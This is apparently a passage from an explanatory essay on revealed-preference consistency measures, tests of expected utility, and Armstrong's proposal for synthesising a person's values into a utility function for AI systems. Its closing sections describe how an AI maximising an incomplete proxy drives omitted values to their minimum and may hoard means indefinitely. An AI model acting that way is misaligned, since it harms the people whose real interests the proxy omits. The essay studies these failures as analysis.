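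Cautious expected utility replaces independence with a weaker axiom, *negative certainty independence*. Under this axiom, a person who likes a gamble at least as much as a sure sum must still do so after both are mixed with the same third option. This allows the usual answers but rules out the reverse pattern, in which someone prefers the 80% chance of 4,000 to the sure 3,000 and then prefers the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000. The reverse pattern was as common as the usual one in the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected. Some of it is probably noise, but caution can't explain any part that reflects real preferences.

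In *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), the same three economists extend the model to people's reluctance to give up what they own, as in the coffee mug experiment, and to their strong dislike of losses. They argue that both, like the attraction of certainty, arise because people are unsure which utility function to use and so choose cautiously.

### When to use which

Local utilities suit decisions that change a person's risks only slightly, such as raising the excess on an insurance policy or moving a little of a pension from shares to bonds. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, points out that a local function doesn't stay the same under large changes in risk. One way to check whether a change is small enough is to estimate its value twice, using the local function at the old risk and then the one at the new risk. In the example of the \$40 or \$160 coin toss, the function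 at $F$ implies that switching to the toss would lose 10, while the function at the toss implies that it would gain 40. The true gain is 15. With the variance rule, the average of the two estimates is always exact, but for other preferences a disagreement this large suggests that neither estimate is reliable.

Local utilities also require smooth preferences, and preferences may not be smooth at certainty. An example is the rule that subtracts 0.15 times the standard deviation from the mean. Starting from a sure 3,000, a 1% risk of losing everything lowers the score by about 75, and a 0.01% risk lowers it by about 4.8. The risk is a hundred times smaller, but the drop in score is only about sixteen times smaller. With a local utility function, the drop would be nearly proportional to the risk once the risk was small enough. That never happens with this rule, so it has no local utility function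 at a sure outcome.

People may well have preferences of this kind. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva cite several experiments in which Allais-type violations became much less frequent once the safer option was no longer quite certain. But the appeal of certainty may not explain the violations. Stecher and co-authors (2020) attribute them to a dislike of receiving nothing, and found weak or no evidence in their own experiments that certainty matters. Giving a low utility to receiving nothing wouldn't be enough to explain the violations, because the contradictions above hold whatever that utility is. The person would have to dislike the mere possibility of receiving nothing, so that the first small chance of it makes a gamble disproportionately less attractive. For someone like that, a local utility function measured among gambles that always pay something could fail once one of the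 options might pay nothing.

The core doesn't require smoothness, and it covers large changes in risk as well as small ones. It suits a modeller who wants to advise a person on very different gambles without adding rankings that the person would reject in another context. However, it doesn't rank the options in Allais's problems. If the person must choose anyway, the cautious rule selects the sure sum, which is reasonable for someone who has shown a preference for certainty. For someone whose answers follow the reverse pattern, the rule would contradict their own choices, and the modeller would do better to leave the options unranked and ask the person.

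## How nearly the axioms must hold

Hardly anyone satisfies every axiom in every choice, so a modeller needs to know how inconsistent people can be before a utility function stops being a useful model of them. People might be "roughly" consistent because few of their choices break an axiom, because the breaches do them little harm, or because some utility function nearly reproduces their choices. These conditions don't always hold together. For example, buying the wrong house is a single mistake, but it can do more harm than overpaying by a few cents every day.

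### Counting mistakes and adding up their cost

Economists often study consistency through shopping. A shopper who buys one basket when another costs no more reveals that they rank the chosen basket at least as high. If the other basket is cheaper, they reveal a strict preference. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function fits a shopper's purchases if and only if these comparisons never run in a circle that contains a strict preference. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, use four indices to measure how serious such circles are:

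- Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share $e$ of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means that the purchases are consistent.
- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that a single utility function can fit.
- The money-pump index, from Echenique, Lee and Shum, is the share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradictions.
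- The minimum cost index, from Dean and Martin, is the cost of the cheapest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every circle, as a share of total spending.

Afriat's index works by ignoring close comparisons. If the shopper buys basket $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, that counts as a preference for $x_t$ over another basket $x_s$ only if

$$e\,(p_t \cdot x_t) \geq p_t \cdot x_s,$$

where $p_t \cdot x_s$ is what $x_s$ would have cost at those prices. A score of 0.95 is what one would expect from a consistent shopper who threw away 5% of the budget.

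Suppose Ann and Ben buy apples and pears for four weeks. The table gives prices per kilo and the kilos of apples and pears in each basket.

| Week | Apples, pears | Budget | Ann buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1, €2 | €10 | 2 and 4 | 3.2 and 3.4 |
| 2 | €2, €1 | €10 | 4 and 2 | 3.4 and 3.2 |
| 3 | €1, €2 | €20 | 12 and 4 | 6.4 and 6.8 |
| 4 | €2, €1 | €20 | 4 and 12 | 6.8 and 6.4 |

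In each of weeks 1 and 2, Ann spent €10 although the other week's basket would have cost only €8 at the time. No utility function fits both purchases, but her other two purchases add no contradictions. Ben contradicts himself in weeks 1 and 2 and again in weeks 3 and 4, each time by only 2% of his budget.

| Index | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Houtman–Maks (higher is better) | 75% | 50% |
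| Money pump (lower is better) | 20% | 2% |
| Minimum cost (lower is better) | 3.3% | 1% |

Ann is more consistent than Ben by the Houtman–Maks index and less consistent by the other three. Her Afriat score depends only on her worst contradiction, so it would still be 0.80 if she made a hundred more purchases without a mistake. The number of mistakes is relevant to predicting which basket a shopper will buy, and their cost is relevant to estimating how much better off the shopper could be. In practice the indices usually agree more closely. Chen and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.81 between them, with the Houtman–Maks index the most likely to differ.

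### Finding the nearest ranking

The swaps index (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) measures how far choices from a finite list of options are from fitting a utility function. As Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) explain in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, one counts, for each choice, how many available options a given ranking places above the chosen one, then adds up the counts. The index is the smallest total across all possible rankings. HodgeRank's cyclic part also measures distance from a utility function, but it requires data on how strong each preference is.

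Suppose a flat-hunter chooses A over B, B over C and C over D, twice each, and then picks D when all four flats are available. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only the last choice, so it is the best ranking by the Houtman–Maks method. But the swaps index counts that contradiction as three swaps, because three flats rank above D. The ranking D, A, B, C contradicts both choices of C over D, but each counts as only one swap, so it is the best ranking by the swaps index. D is therefore the flat-hunter's least preferred flat by the Houtman–Maks method and the favourite by the swaps index.

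The swaps index makes sense if people rarely mistake the worst option for the best. But if the flat-hunter clicked on the wrong flat by accident, it shouldn't matter how far down the list that flat was, and counting mistakes seems more sensible.

### Distance from expected utility

A perfect Afriat score shows only that some utility function fits the choices, and that function need not be an expected utility function. Suppose a subject divides a budget between two accounts, and a fair coin decides which account pays out. The subject spends everything on account 1, whatever the prices. These choices maximise the points in account 1, so they get an Afriat score of 1. But when points in account 1 cost twice as much, the same money would have bought twice as many points in account 2, with the same chance of a payout. Nobody who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less would then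 spend everything on account 1.

Echenique and his co-authors therefore look at how people respond to prices. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the points in the two accounts, $p_1$ and $p_2$ their prices, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the probabilities of a payout. Someone who maximises expected utility and puts points in both accounts chooses so that

$$\frac{\mu_1 u'(x_1)}{\mu_2 u'(x_2)} = \frac{p_1}{p_2},$$

where $u'(x)$ is the utility of a little more money. For a risk-averse person, each additional point adds less utility than the last. If the accounts are equally likely to pay out, such a person never puts more points in the more expensive one.

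Echenique and colleagues' measure, $e_*$, is the smallest $e$ for which the choices would fit expected utility if the person misperceived relative prices by a factor of at most $1+e$. If account 1 cost up to twice as much as account 2, the subject who always buys account 1 has an $e_*$ of 1, because even their worst choice would fit expected utility if they saw the two prices as equal. Echenique and colleagues prove that $e_*$ is the same if the person instead misjudges the probabilities, or if their utilities vary from one choice to the next.

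They applied the measure to three online experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, in which 3,724 people each made 25 choices of this kind. Only five people's choices fitted expected utility exactly. The median $e_*$ was 2.7 in the Dutch experiment and 2.5 and 2.1 in the American ones. A person with an $e_*$ of 2.5 must have misperceived relative prices by a factor of 3.5 in at least one choice.

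Afriat's index missed much of this. Among people with a perfect Afriat score, $e_*$ varied as widely as in the whole sample, and many had put more points in the more expensive account at least once. People who were younger, employed or scored higher on cognitive tests tended to make choices closer to expected utility.

A utility function may predict well even when $e_*$ is large. One subject divided the points almost equally every time, as a very cautious expected-utility maximiser would. This subject's $e_*$ was large because the small departures from an equal split didn't follow the prices as expected utility requires. Slightly different choices would have fit the theory, but $e_*$ measures how much the prices would have to change. Echenique and colleagues consider this a strength, because a theory can't be tested if every error can be excused, but it is a drawback for someone who only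 wants to predict how the subject will divide the points.

They also tested whether ordinary misperception of prices could explain the results. Even under the least favourable assumptions they tried, the test rejected expected utility for only 30% of people in the Dutch experiment and for 11% and 21% in the American ones. These rates depend heavily on how much misperception counts as ordinary, so they are weak evidence that the other subjects maximise expected utility.

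### From small violations to small errors

An index describes choices that a person has already made. If we can bound how far the person departs from independence, we can also work out how wrong expected utility can be about new choices.

Suppose a person ranks lotteries by a value scale $V$, and mixing any two lotteries shifts the value by at most $\varepsilon$ from the weighted average:

$$\bigl|V(ap+(1-a)q) - aV(p) - (1-a)V(q)\bigr| \leq \varepsilon.$$

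Let $u(x) = V(x)$ be the utility of each sure outcome $x$, and let $U(p)$ be the expected utility of lottery $p$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $V$ and $U$ are the same.

A lottery with two outcomes is a mixture of two sure outcomes, so $U$ differs from $V$ by at most $\varepsilon$. A lottery with four outcomes is a mixture of two lotteries with two outcomes each. The mixing adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Each half already has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the mixture takes a weighted average of those errors, so together they also contribute at most $\varepsilon$. The total is at most $2\varepsilon$. Eight outcomes split into two halves of four, which gives $3\varepsilon$, and every further doubling adds one more $\varepsilon$. For a lottery with $n$ outcomes,

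$$|V(p) - U(p)| \leq \varepsilon \lceil \log_2 n \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A lottery with 1,000 outcomes needs ten rounds of halving, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, so the error is at most $10\varepsilon$.

Write $\delta$ for this limit. If someone chooses $p$ because its expected utility is at least as high as that of $q$, then

$$V(p) \geq U(p) - \delta \geq U(q) - \delta \geq V(q) - 2\delta.$$

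Choosing by the approximation therefore costs at most $2\delta$, or $20\varepsilon$ with 1,000 outcomes, however many lotteries are on offer.

Suppose a person scores each lottery by its average payout minus 0.01 times its variance, and all the prizes lie between \$40 and \$60. Mixing two lotteries then lowers the score below the weighted average by $0.01\,a(1-a)$ times the squared difference between their average payouts. This is at most $0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 20^2 = 1$, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. A coin toss for \$40 or \$60 has a score of 49 and an expected utility of 50. Going by expected utility would therefore mean choosing the toss over a sure \$49.50, a loss of 0.50 by the person's own scoring, which is well within the limit of 2.

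With 1,000 prizes in the same range, the formula allows an error of 10, but the real error is still at most 1, because the variance can't exceed 100. The formula overestimates the error here because it must hold for every possible $V$. If the prizes range from \$0 to \$200 instead, $\varepsilon$ rises to 100, and the guarantee is useless.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation starts from a value scale, so it applies only to people who already rank all lotteries without gaps or cycles.

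The size of $\varepsilon$ also depends on the scale of $V$. A person who maximises the expected square root of money satisfies independence perfectly, so $\varepsilon$ is zero if $V$ is the expected square root. But $V$ could instead be the person's certainty equivalent, which gives the same ranking. On that scale, a coin toss for \$0 or \$100 is worth \$25, while the average of its outcomes is \$50, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 25. A modeller should therefore look for a scale on which $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The limit on the loss is in the units of that scale, which needn't be money.

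The limit must also hold for every mixture, and no finite number of answers can establish that. A function fitted to a few answers may have much larger errors elsewhere, and these errors tend to grow when someone searches for the option the function ranks highest.

A closely related problem in mathematics concerns approximately convex functions. A function is convex if its value at a mixture is never above the weighted average of its values at the points being mixed, and $\varepsilon$-approximately convex if it never exceeds that average by more than $\varepsilon$. Hyers and Ulam proved that every $\varepsilon$-approximately convex function is close to a convex one. According to *A general theory of almost convex functions*, the two differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}C(n)\varepsilon$, where $C(n)$ depends only on the number of dimensions. *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best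 Constants* finds the best possible constants by studying approximately convex functions on a simplex that are zero at its corners. The lotteries over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex whose corners are the sure outcomes. Since $V$ and $U$ agree on every sure outcome, their difference is a function of this kind.

Hyers and Ulam limit the shift in only one direction, while the derivation above limits it in both. Expected utility requires both limits, because a value scale can be exactly convex, and so satisfy their condition with $\varepsilon = 0$, but still be far from any weighted average.

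### Seventy-five choices among seven lotteries

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) tested several axioms at once on 308 people in Britain and Germany. They built 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries from a set of seven, and showed each menu five times without feedback. Subjects could postpone a choice, but they lost 50 cents or pence if the experimenters then drew that choice for payment.

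When a subject picked one lottery in some rounds and another in the rest, Dohmen and Gerasimou recorded both as chosen, since the subject might be indifferent, rather than automatically treating the change as a mistake. Counted this way, 80 subjects (26%) kept to one ranking in all 75 decisions, and 46 of those rankings included ties. Only 53 subjects (17%) also met every test of expected utility.

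The table shows how many subjects satisfied each condition when Dohmen and Gerasimou combined the five rounds in this way.

| Condition | Subjects who satisfied it | Places where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness: no menu at which the subject always postpones | 286 (93%) | 15 menus |
| Dominance: never choosing a plainly worse lottery from a pair | 282 (92%) | 2 pairs |
| Independence | 194 (63%) | 1 pair of menus |
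| Stable attitude to risk: always safer, always riskier, or always indifferent | 178 (58%) | 3 pairs of menus |
| Transitivity | 156 (51%) | 5 triples |
| Contraction consistency: a chosen lottery stays acceptable when others leave the menu | 153 (50%) | 20 pairs of menus |
| No reversals: never choosing a lottery after rejecting it in favour of another that is still available | 88 (29%) | more than 20 pairs of menus |

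Dohmen and Gerasimou's results don't show that people find independence easier to follow than transitivity, because subjects could violate transitivity in five places and independence in only one. None of the subjects who violated transitivity had a strict cycle among pairs, so their violations involved ties or postponed choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou also avoided the near-certain prizes that make Allais's problems so effective at producing violations of independence. They had subjects compare two lotteries with the same average payout, then compare the same two after each was mixed with a 50% chance of nothing.

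Subjects became more consistent with practice. If we take each round separately and allow no ties, 34% of subjects made choices that fitted a ranking in the first round and 57.5% did in the last. The share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24% to 40%. On average, subjects would have had to change 1.45 of 15 choices to fit a ranking in the first round and 0.86 in the last. The number of subjects who violated transitivity fell from 77 to 36, but the number who violated independence fell only from 98 to 76.

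Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that this could justify analysing mainly the later choices. That is reasonable if subjects were discovering what they wanted. But their average decision time also fell from about 21 seconds to 8, so some may have settled on a quick rule or remembered their earlier answers. The later choices would then be easier to fit with a utility function, but might be less informative about what subjects would choose outside the experiment.

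### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Chen and colleagues checked whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent when they shop. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and had each make 22 choices between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. They also had two years of data on the same customers' meat and vegetable purchases, which they grouped by month.

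The average Afriat scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But customers' scores in the two settings were essentially uncorrelated on all four indices Chen and colleagues used.

Scores correlated more strongly between similar tasks. In a second experiment, 302 other customers chose between risky accounts, divided money with a stranger, and divided a food budget between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on these tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41, while correlations within the supermarket between different foods or different years were below 0.2.

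A high score in a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that a utility function will fit the same person's shopping. Someone might be careful with unfamiliar gambles and buy groceries out of habit, or the reverse. Measurement may also explain some of the missing correlation, because researchers set the budget in an experiment but have to reconstruct a shopper's budget from purchases.

### When a good score means a weak test

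Some sets of choices can't reveal inconsistency. If Ann had shopped only in weeks 1 and 3, when prices were the same but her week 3 budget was twice as large, she couldn't have contradicted herself. She couldn't afford her week 3 basket in week 1, so buying the week 1 basket didn't show whether she preferred it. She would have scored 1 even if she had chosen her baskets at random. Only budgets that cross, so that each allows something the other doesn't, can produce a contradiction.

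A different weakness of Dohmen and Gerasimou's test of independence is that a subject choosing at random would usually pass it. Over five rounds, a subject who tossed a coin at every menu of two lotteries would have a 15/16 chance of picking each lottery in a given menu at least once, and would then appear indifferent between them. This subject would pass the test about 88% of the time, whereas 63% of the real subjects passed.

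Combining several tests solves much of this problem. The coin-tosser would have to pick the better lottery all ten times to pass the dominance test, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A subject who chose at random from all 15 menus would also have less than a 1% chance of appearing indifferent among all the options in every menu, because some menus have three or four lotteries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the 26% who kept to a stable ranking.

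Chen and colleagues simulated shoppers who spent at random. Only 1.5% of the simulated scores in the experiment and 6.2% of those in the supermarket were above 0.9, which suggests that both tests were strong. But real shoppers don't spend at random even when they ignore prices. They may spend roughly the same share of their budget on meat every month, and such shoppers get high scores because nearly constant shares are almost consistent with a utility function.

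Chen and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison. They shuffled each person's own spending shares among the budgets and checked whether the real order scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed, but only 23% of the same people passed in the supermarket. So an average score of about 0.94 was good evidence that people responded sensibly to prices in the experiment, but much weaker evidence that they did so in the supermarket. Failing this comparison doesn't prove that a shopper is inconsistent, because if the shares hardly vary, shuffling them hardly changes the score and the result is largely chance.

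The score also depends on the number of choices, because fewer choices can contradict each other in fewer ways. When Chen and colleagues scored each season separately, with only six of the 24 monthly purchases in each, the average rose to about 0.995. Combining spring and autumn lowered the score by 0.012, while combining two random halves of the same purchases lowered it by 0.009. Most of the rise therefore came from the smaller number of purchases, although the remaining difference was statistically significant and might reflect a stable utility function for each season.

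The same problem helps explain why the Danish households that Crawford and Pless studied scored only 0.51, when earlier studies of grocery purchases found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. The earlier studies had about 25 monthly observations per household, while Crawford and Pless had an average of 129 days. They argue that daily data reveal real waste that monthly totals hide, which is plausible. But a household buys only a few products on any one day, so 98% of the prices they needed were missing, and they filled the gaps with random draws from the prices recorded for other purchases. A single badly wrong price can create a serious contradiction, and the worst contradictions determine Afriat's index. The daily score may therefore exaggerate the waste, though the monthly scores may also understate it.

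## Combining partial preferences and extending them to new cases

Ann's purchases show how she compares baskets of fruit. She presumably also has preferences about her health, her friends and people she will never meet, but her purchases can't show how she weighs these against each other. Stuart Armstrong has proposed a procedure for combining all of a person's partial preferences into one utility function that covers every possible situation. He designed it for AI systems that act on someone's behalf.

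Armstrong wants the function to be adequate, not ideal. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an early sketch of the procedure, requires that the function not lead to anything the person would now call a disaster. The function must also reflect each of the person's strong preferences unless their other preferences strongly oppose it.

### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

Armstrong agrees that people's preferences are very far from forming a utility function. He wants one mainly because he expects it to be stable. He thinks events tend to push an agent with any other kind of preferences into maximising some utility function, and he would rather choose an adequate function now than leave the result to chance. A utility function is also easier to transfer to another agent or situation than most other descriptions of what someone wants.

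The argument from stability seems weaker than he suggests. Someone whose preferences are circular may be under pressure to change them, but someone with gaps in their preferences can avoid losses by never accepting an option that ranks below one they gave up, so they have little reason to fill the gaps. The function's ease of transfer is an advantage, provided that the function is still right in the new situation.

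### From brief questions to a single function

The procedure starts with brief hypothetical questions, such as whether someone walking past a restaurant would like some sushi. The wording of even these questions can affect the answer. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a person who has never thought about liposuction. They turn against it if the description they hear starts with "lazy people can cheat by", and accept it if it starts with "efficient people can optimise by".

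Each answer gets a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels. Armstrong would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's ordinary concepts may not apply there.

The modeller then groups similar preferences and generalises them to all situations. A fear of walking down a particular alley might become an aversion to theft and violence everywhere. That aversion would still give no guidance about other aspects of life, such as friendship or art. Some preferences, such as a preference for "natural" things, are harder to extend because it may be unclear what the word means in a very different world. Armstrong would instead extend the qualities people associate with the word, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting.

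The generalised preferences also need a common scale. Armstrong mentions that this could come from a general rule for rescaling them or from the trade-offs that people make themselves. Suppose a rule scores the flats on a list linearly, from 0 for the worst commute or rent to 1 for the best. Commutes on the list range from 10 to 60 minutes and monthly rents from €800 to €1,300. Flat $x$ has a 25-minute commute and costs €1,200 a month, so it scores 0.7 for its commute and 0.2 for its rent. Flat $y$ has a 50-minute commute and costs €900, so it scores 0.2 and 0.8, and its total is higher, at 1.0 to 0.9.

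Now someone adds a mansion at €5,300 a month to the list. The rent scores of $x$ and $y$ rise to 0.91 and 0.98, and $x$ wins by 1.61 to 1.18. The flat-hunter would never rent the mansion, but adding it reverses the choice. Asking the flat-hunter about trade-offs avoids this. If they would pay €6 a month for each minute saved, the shorter commute is worth €150 a month, which is less than the €300 difference in rent, so flat $y$ is better with or without the mansion on the list.

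Once the preferences share a scale, the modeller adds them up. A sum can find compromises between preferences that seem opposed. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. But a sum also allows a large gain in one respect to make up for losing another entirely. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests using a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. One common version combines two scores $s$ and $t$ as

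$$-\ln\bigl(e^{-s} + e^{-t}\bigr).$$

Scores of 5 and 5 give about 4.3, while scores of 9 and 1 give about 1.0, although both pairs add up to 10.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous or to care less about their looks. In Armstrong's procedure, these wishes raise or lower the weights of other preferences. In the early sketch, they can't lower a weight below zero. Suppose someone wants to be slim with a weight of 3, and wishes with a weight of 4 that they didn't care about it. The weight on being slim falls to 0 rather than −1, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

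Two such wishes can also oppose each other. Suppose someone wants to trust their first reactions more than their reflections, and also wants the opposite, each with a weight of 1. Applying either wish first cancels the other. The early sketch averages over all orders, so each wish keeps a weight of 1/2. In the later version, a wish can adjust only the preferences on levels below its own. That prevents this kind of conflict, but someone has to decide which wish belongs on which level.

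Charlie Steiner, who is sympathetic to the project, doubts that these wishes are reliable. He observes in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous to act on. When the programmer Wei Dai raised a similar worry, Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. This is sensible, but it means the modeller decides which of the person's preferences to trust.

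### Five comparisons combined in two ways

Armstrong first tried to combine comparisons by adding them up, but found that this fails in a small example. A person ranks A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E, each with a weight of 1. Each comparison adds half a point to the preferred outcome and subtracts half a point from the other. A wins twice, and B wins three times and loses once, so both score 1, even though the person ranked A above B. If the person also ranked B over a sixth outcome, B would overtake A just because it had appeared in another comparison.

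Addition also produces the wrong distances. Together, the comparisons of A with B and B with C place A above C by a distance of 1. Including the direct comparison of A with C increases that distance to 2, although the person's preference for A over C has a weight of only 1.

Armstrong's later method treats each weight as a target for the difference in utility. If comparison $i$ ranks $x_i$ over $y_i$ with weight $w_i$, the method chooses the utilities that minimise

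$$\sum_i w_i\bigl(u(x_i) - u(y_i) - w_i\bigr)^2.$$

When every weight is 1, this is the same least-squares fit that HodgeRank uses for cyclic preferences. Only differences matter, so we can set $u(B) = 0$. D and E each appear in one comparison and can meet their targets exactly, at −1. The targets for A, B and C conflict, because A should be 1 above B and B should be 1 above C, but A should also be only 1 above C. The problem treats A and C symmetrically, so let $u(A) = a$ and $u(C) = -a$. The remaining part of the sum is

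$$2(a-1)^2 + (2a-1)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a = 2/3$. A is therefore 2/3 above B, and B is 2/3 above C. The distance from A to C is 4/3, a compromise between the 1 that the person stated and the 2 that their other answers imply.

| Outcome | Simple addition | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

The methods also disagree about C and D, which the person never compared.

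The weight appears twice in the formula because it measures both how much better one outcome is and how important it is to get the comparison right. Armstrong thinks the two are usually correlated in people. But someone can be certain that €101 is better than €100 even though the difference is tiny, and with a low weight, the method could reverse that ranking if it conflicted with other rankings.

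The result also depends on which questions the interviewer asks. Without the comparison of A with C, the utilities of A and C would be 1 and −1, and C would tie with D. Learning that A is better than C raises C above D. If the interviewer had asked about A and D instead and got the same kind of answer, D would have risen above C. In principle, Armstrong's procedure includes the answers to all suitable brief questions, even those that nobody asks, so the interviewer can't choose the result by choosing the questions. The modeller still has to decide when two questions count as the same. If ten slightly different comparisons of A with C are counted separately, the difference between the utilities of A and C falls from 4/3 to about 1.05. Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much because all the resulting functions will be acceptable, which is more plausible for avoiding disasters than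 for ranking C and D.

### Outcomes that no comparison links

Suppose the person had ranked only A over C and B over D. Least squares would determine the difference in utility within each pair, but not between the pairs. Adding 100 to the utilities of both A and C would fit the answers just as well. To get a single function, Armstrong gives each linked group of outcomes the same average utility, so A and B get 1/2, C and D get −1/2, and E gets 0.

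Nothing in the person's answers supports this assumption, and it can produce absurd results. Suppose someone says that more social connection is better when everyone has enough food and shelter, and that a safety net is better than none when they live in extreme poverty. If both groups have the same average, poverty with a safety net ranks above a comfortable life with little social connection. When a reader raised this problem, Armstrong replied that the person also has a third preference, for having their needs met over living in poverty. That comparison would link the two groups and solve the problem, if the modeller knows about it.

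The scores can also depend on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. An early version of the method spaced the outcomes in each group two points apart, centred on zero. Suppose someone has ranked four flats in the north of a city and three in the south, but has never compared the two areas. The northern flats get −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the southern ones get −2, 0 and 2, so the best northern flat scores highest. Now suppose the worst southern flat is listed three times, with trivial differences that the person can still rank. The south then has five entries, scored from −4 to 4, and its best flat scores highest. Armstrong responded to a similar example by treating the trivial differences as a separate preference with a very low weight. This works if the modeller can tell which differences are trivial.

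### Whether there is anything to recover

Wei Dai objected to the step that generalises preferences to all situations. He values good conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. People try to extend ideas like this through philosophy, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could do it for them. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the modeller works out what a person's mental symbols refer to. Assigning the problem to that step doesn't make it easier, because a function that covers every situation still has to score those where nobody knows who is conscious.

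Steiner questioned whether there is a right answer for the procedure to find. In his view, people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only relative to some way of modelling them. Once someone has chosen a model of a person and a procedure for learning their values, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong answered that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that he wants a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. The two views are fairly close, since Armstrong also says that he is constructing the function rather than discovering it. A modeller can still check the function against individual partial preferences and against what the person thinks of its results, but neither check shows that it is the only correct one.

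Steiner also argues that how a preference extends depends on the concepts a person uses. Someone who wants to be "healthy" might make the same choices today as someone who wants their organs to keep working as a detailed description specifies. With more advanced technology, the first person might be glad to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse because they want to keep their organs as they are. We can't tell which of these people want by watching their ordinary health choices.

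### A substitute that works at first

A function can match a person's preferences in every case anyone has checked and still lead to a bad choice when someone maximises it. Suppose a man spends $x$ of his 100 free hours a month on music and $y$ with friends, and his true utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. An interviewer who asks only about music would approximate his utility as $\sqrt{x}$.

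| Music, friends | Substitute utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 36, 36 | 6 | 12 |
| 64, 36 | 8 | 14 |
| 100, 0 | 10 | 10 |

The man starts with 28 unused hours, and spending them on music makes him better off by both measures. After that, more music means less time with his friends. The substitute keeps rising, but his true utility falls to 10, lower than when he started. The substitute would have looked reliable if someone had checked it after the first change, because his time with friends had stayed the same.

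*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this is a general problem. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes that all use up limited resources, and a machine maximises a substitute that covers only some of them. If the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the substitute.

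The final state isn't always terrible. The man can't spend less than zero hours with his friends, so his true utility never falls below 10. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited under the following conditions:

- The person's true utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, and so does the use of resources.
- The substitute is continuous, increases with every attribute it covers, and omits at least one.
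- The machine keeps going until the substitute reaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if there is no highest value.
- For any level of utility, the states that are possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

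The machine then eventually lowers the person's utility to or below any level we choose, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary for this to hold for every such substitute. The condition tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each further increase in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the substitute covers only revenue and engagement. Using the spare resources raises the total to about 19.5. By the time the substitute reaches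 its maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the other two scores are zero, and the total is about 14.1. They found that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the substitute covers.

These results concern complete maximisation. If the man uses $\sqrt{x}$ only to compare two plans that each leave him about 36 hours for his friends, the omission hardly matters.

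A substitute can also go wrong by valuing something that is only a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can be enough to make the substitute fail. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 100 points, but it takes 1,000 steps to be able to reach it again. If the substitute also gives 5 points for each step spent holding the means to the goal, then never using the means yields an average of 5 points per step, while using it yields only about 0.1. Someone who maximised the substitute would therefore hold on to the means forever. This could easily happen with partial preferences, because a wish to be rich, for example, may be mostly a wish for what money can buy.

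### The option with the highest estimate

Even if a utility function omits nothing, its highest-scoring option is likely to be worse than its score suggests. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the scores are unbiased estimates, meaning that each is correct on average. Choosing the highest score tends to select an option that was overestimated.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

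$$V_c - \mu_c \;\geq\; V_c - \mu_b \;\geq\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first inequality holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $c$, and the second because $c$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$. The last difference averages zero, so the chosen option is not underestimated on average. It is overestimated on average if errors sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

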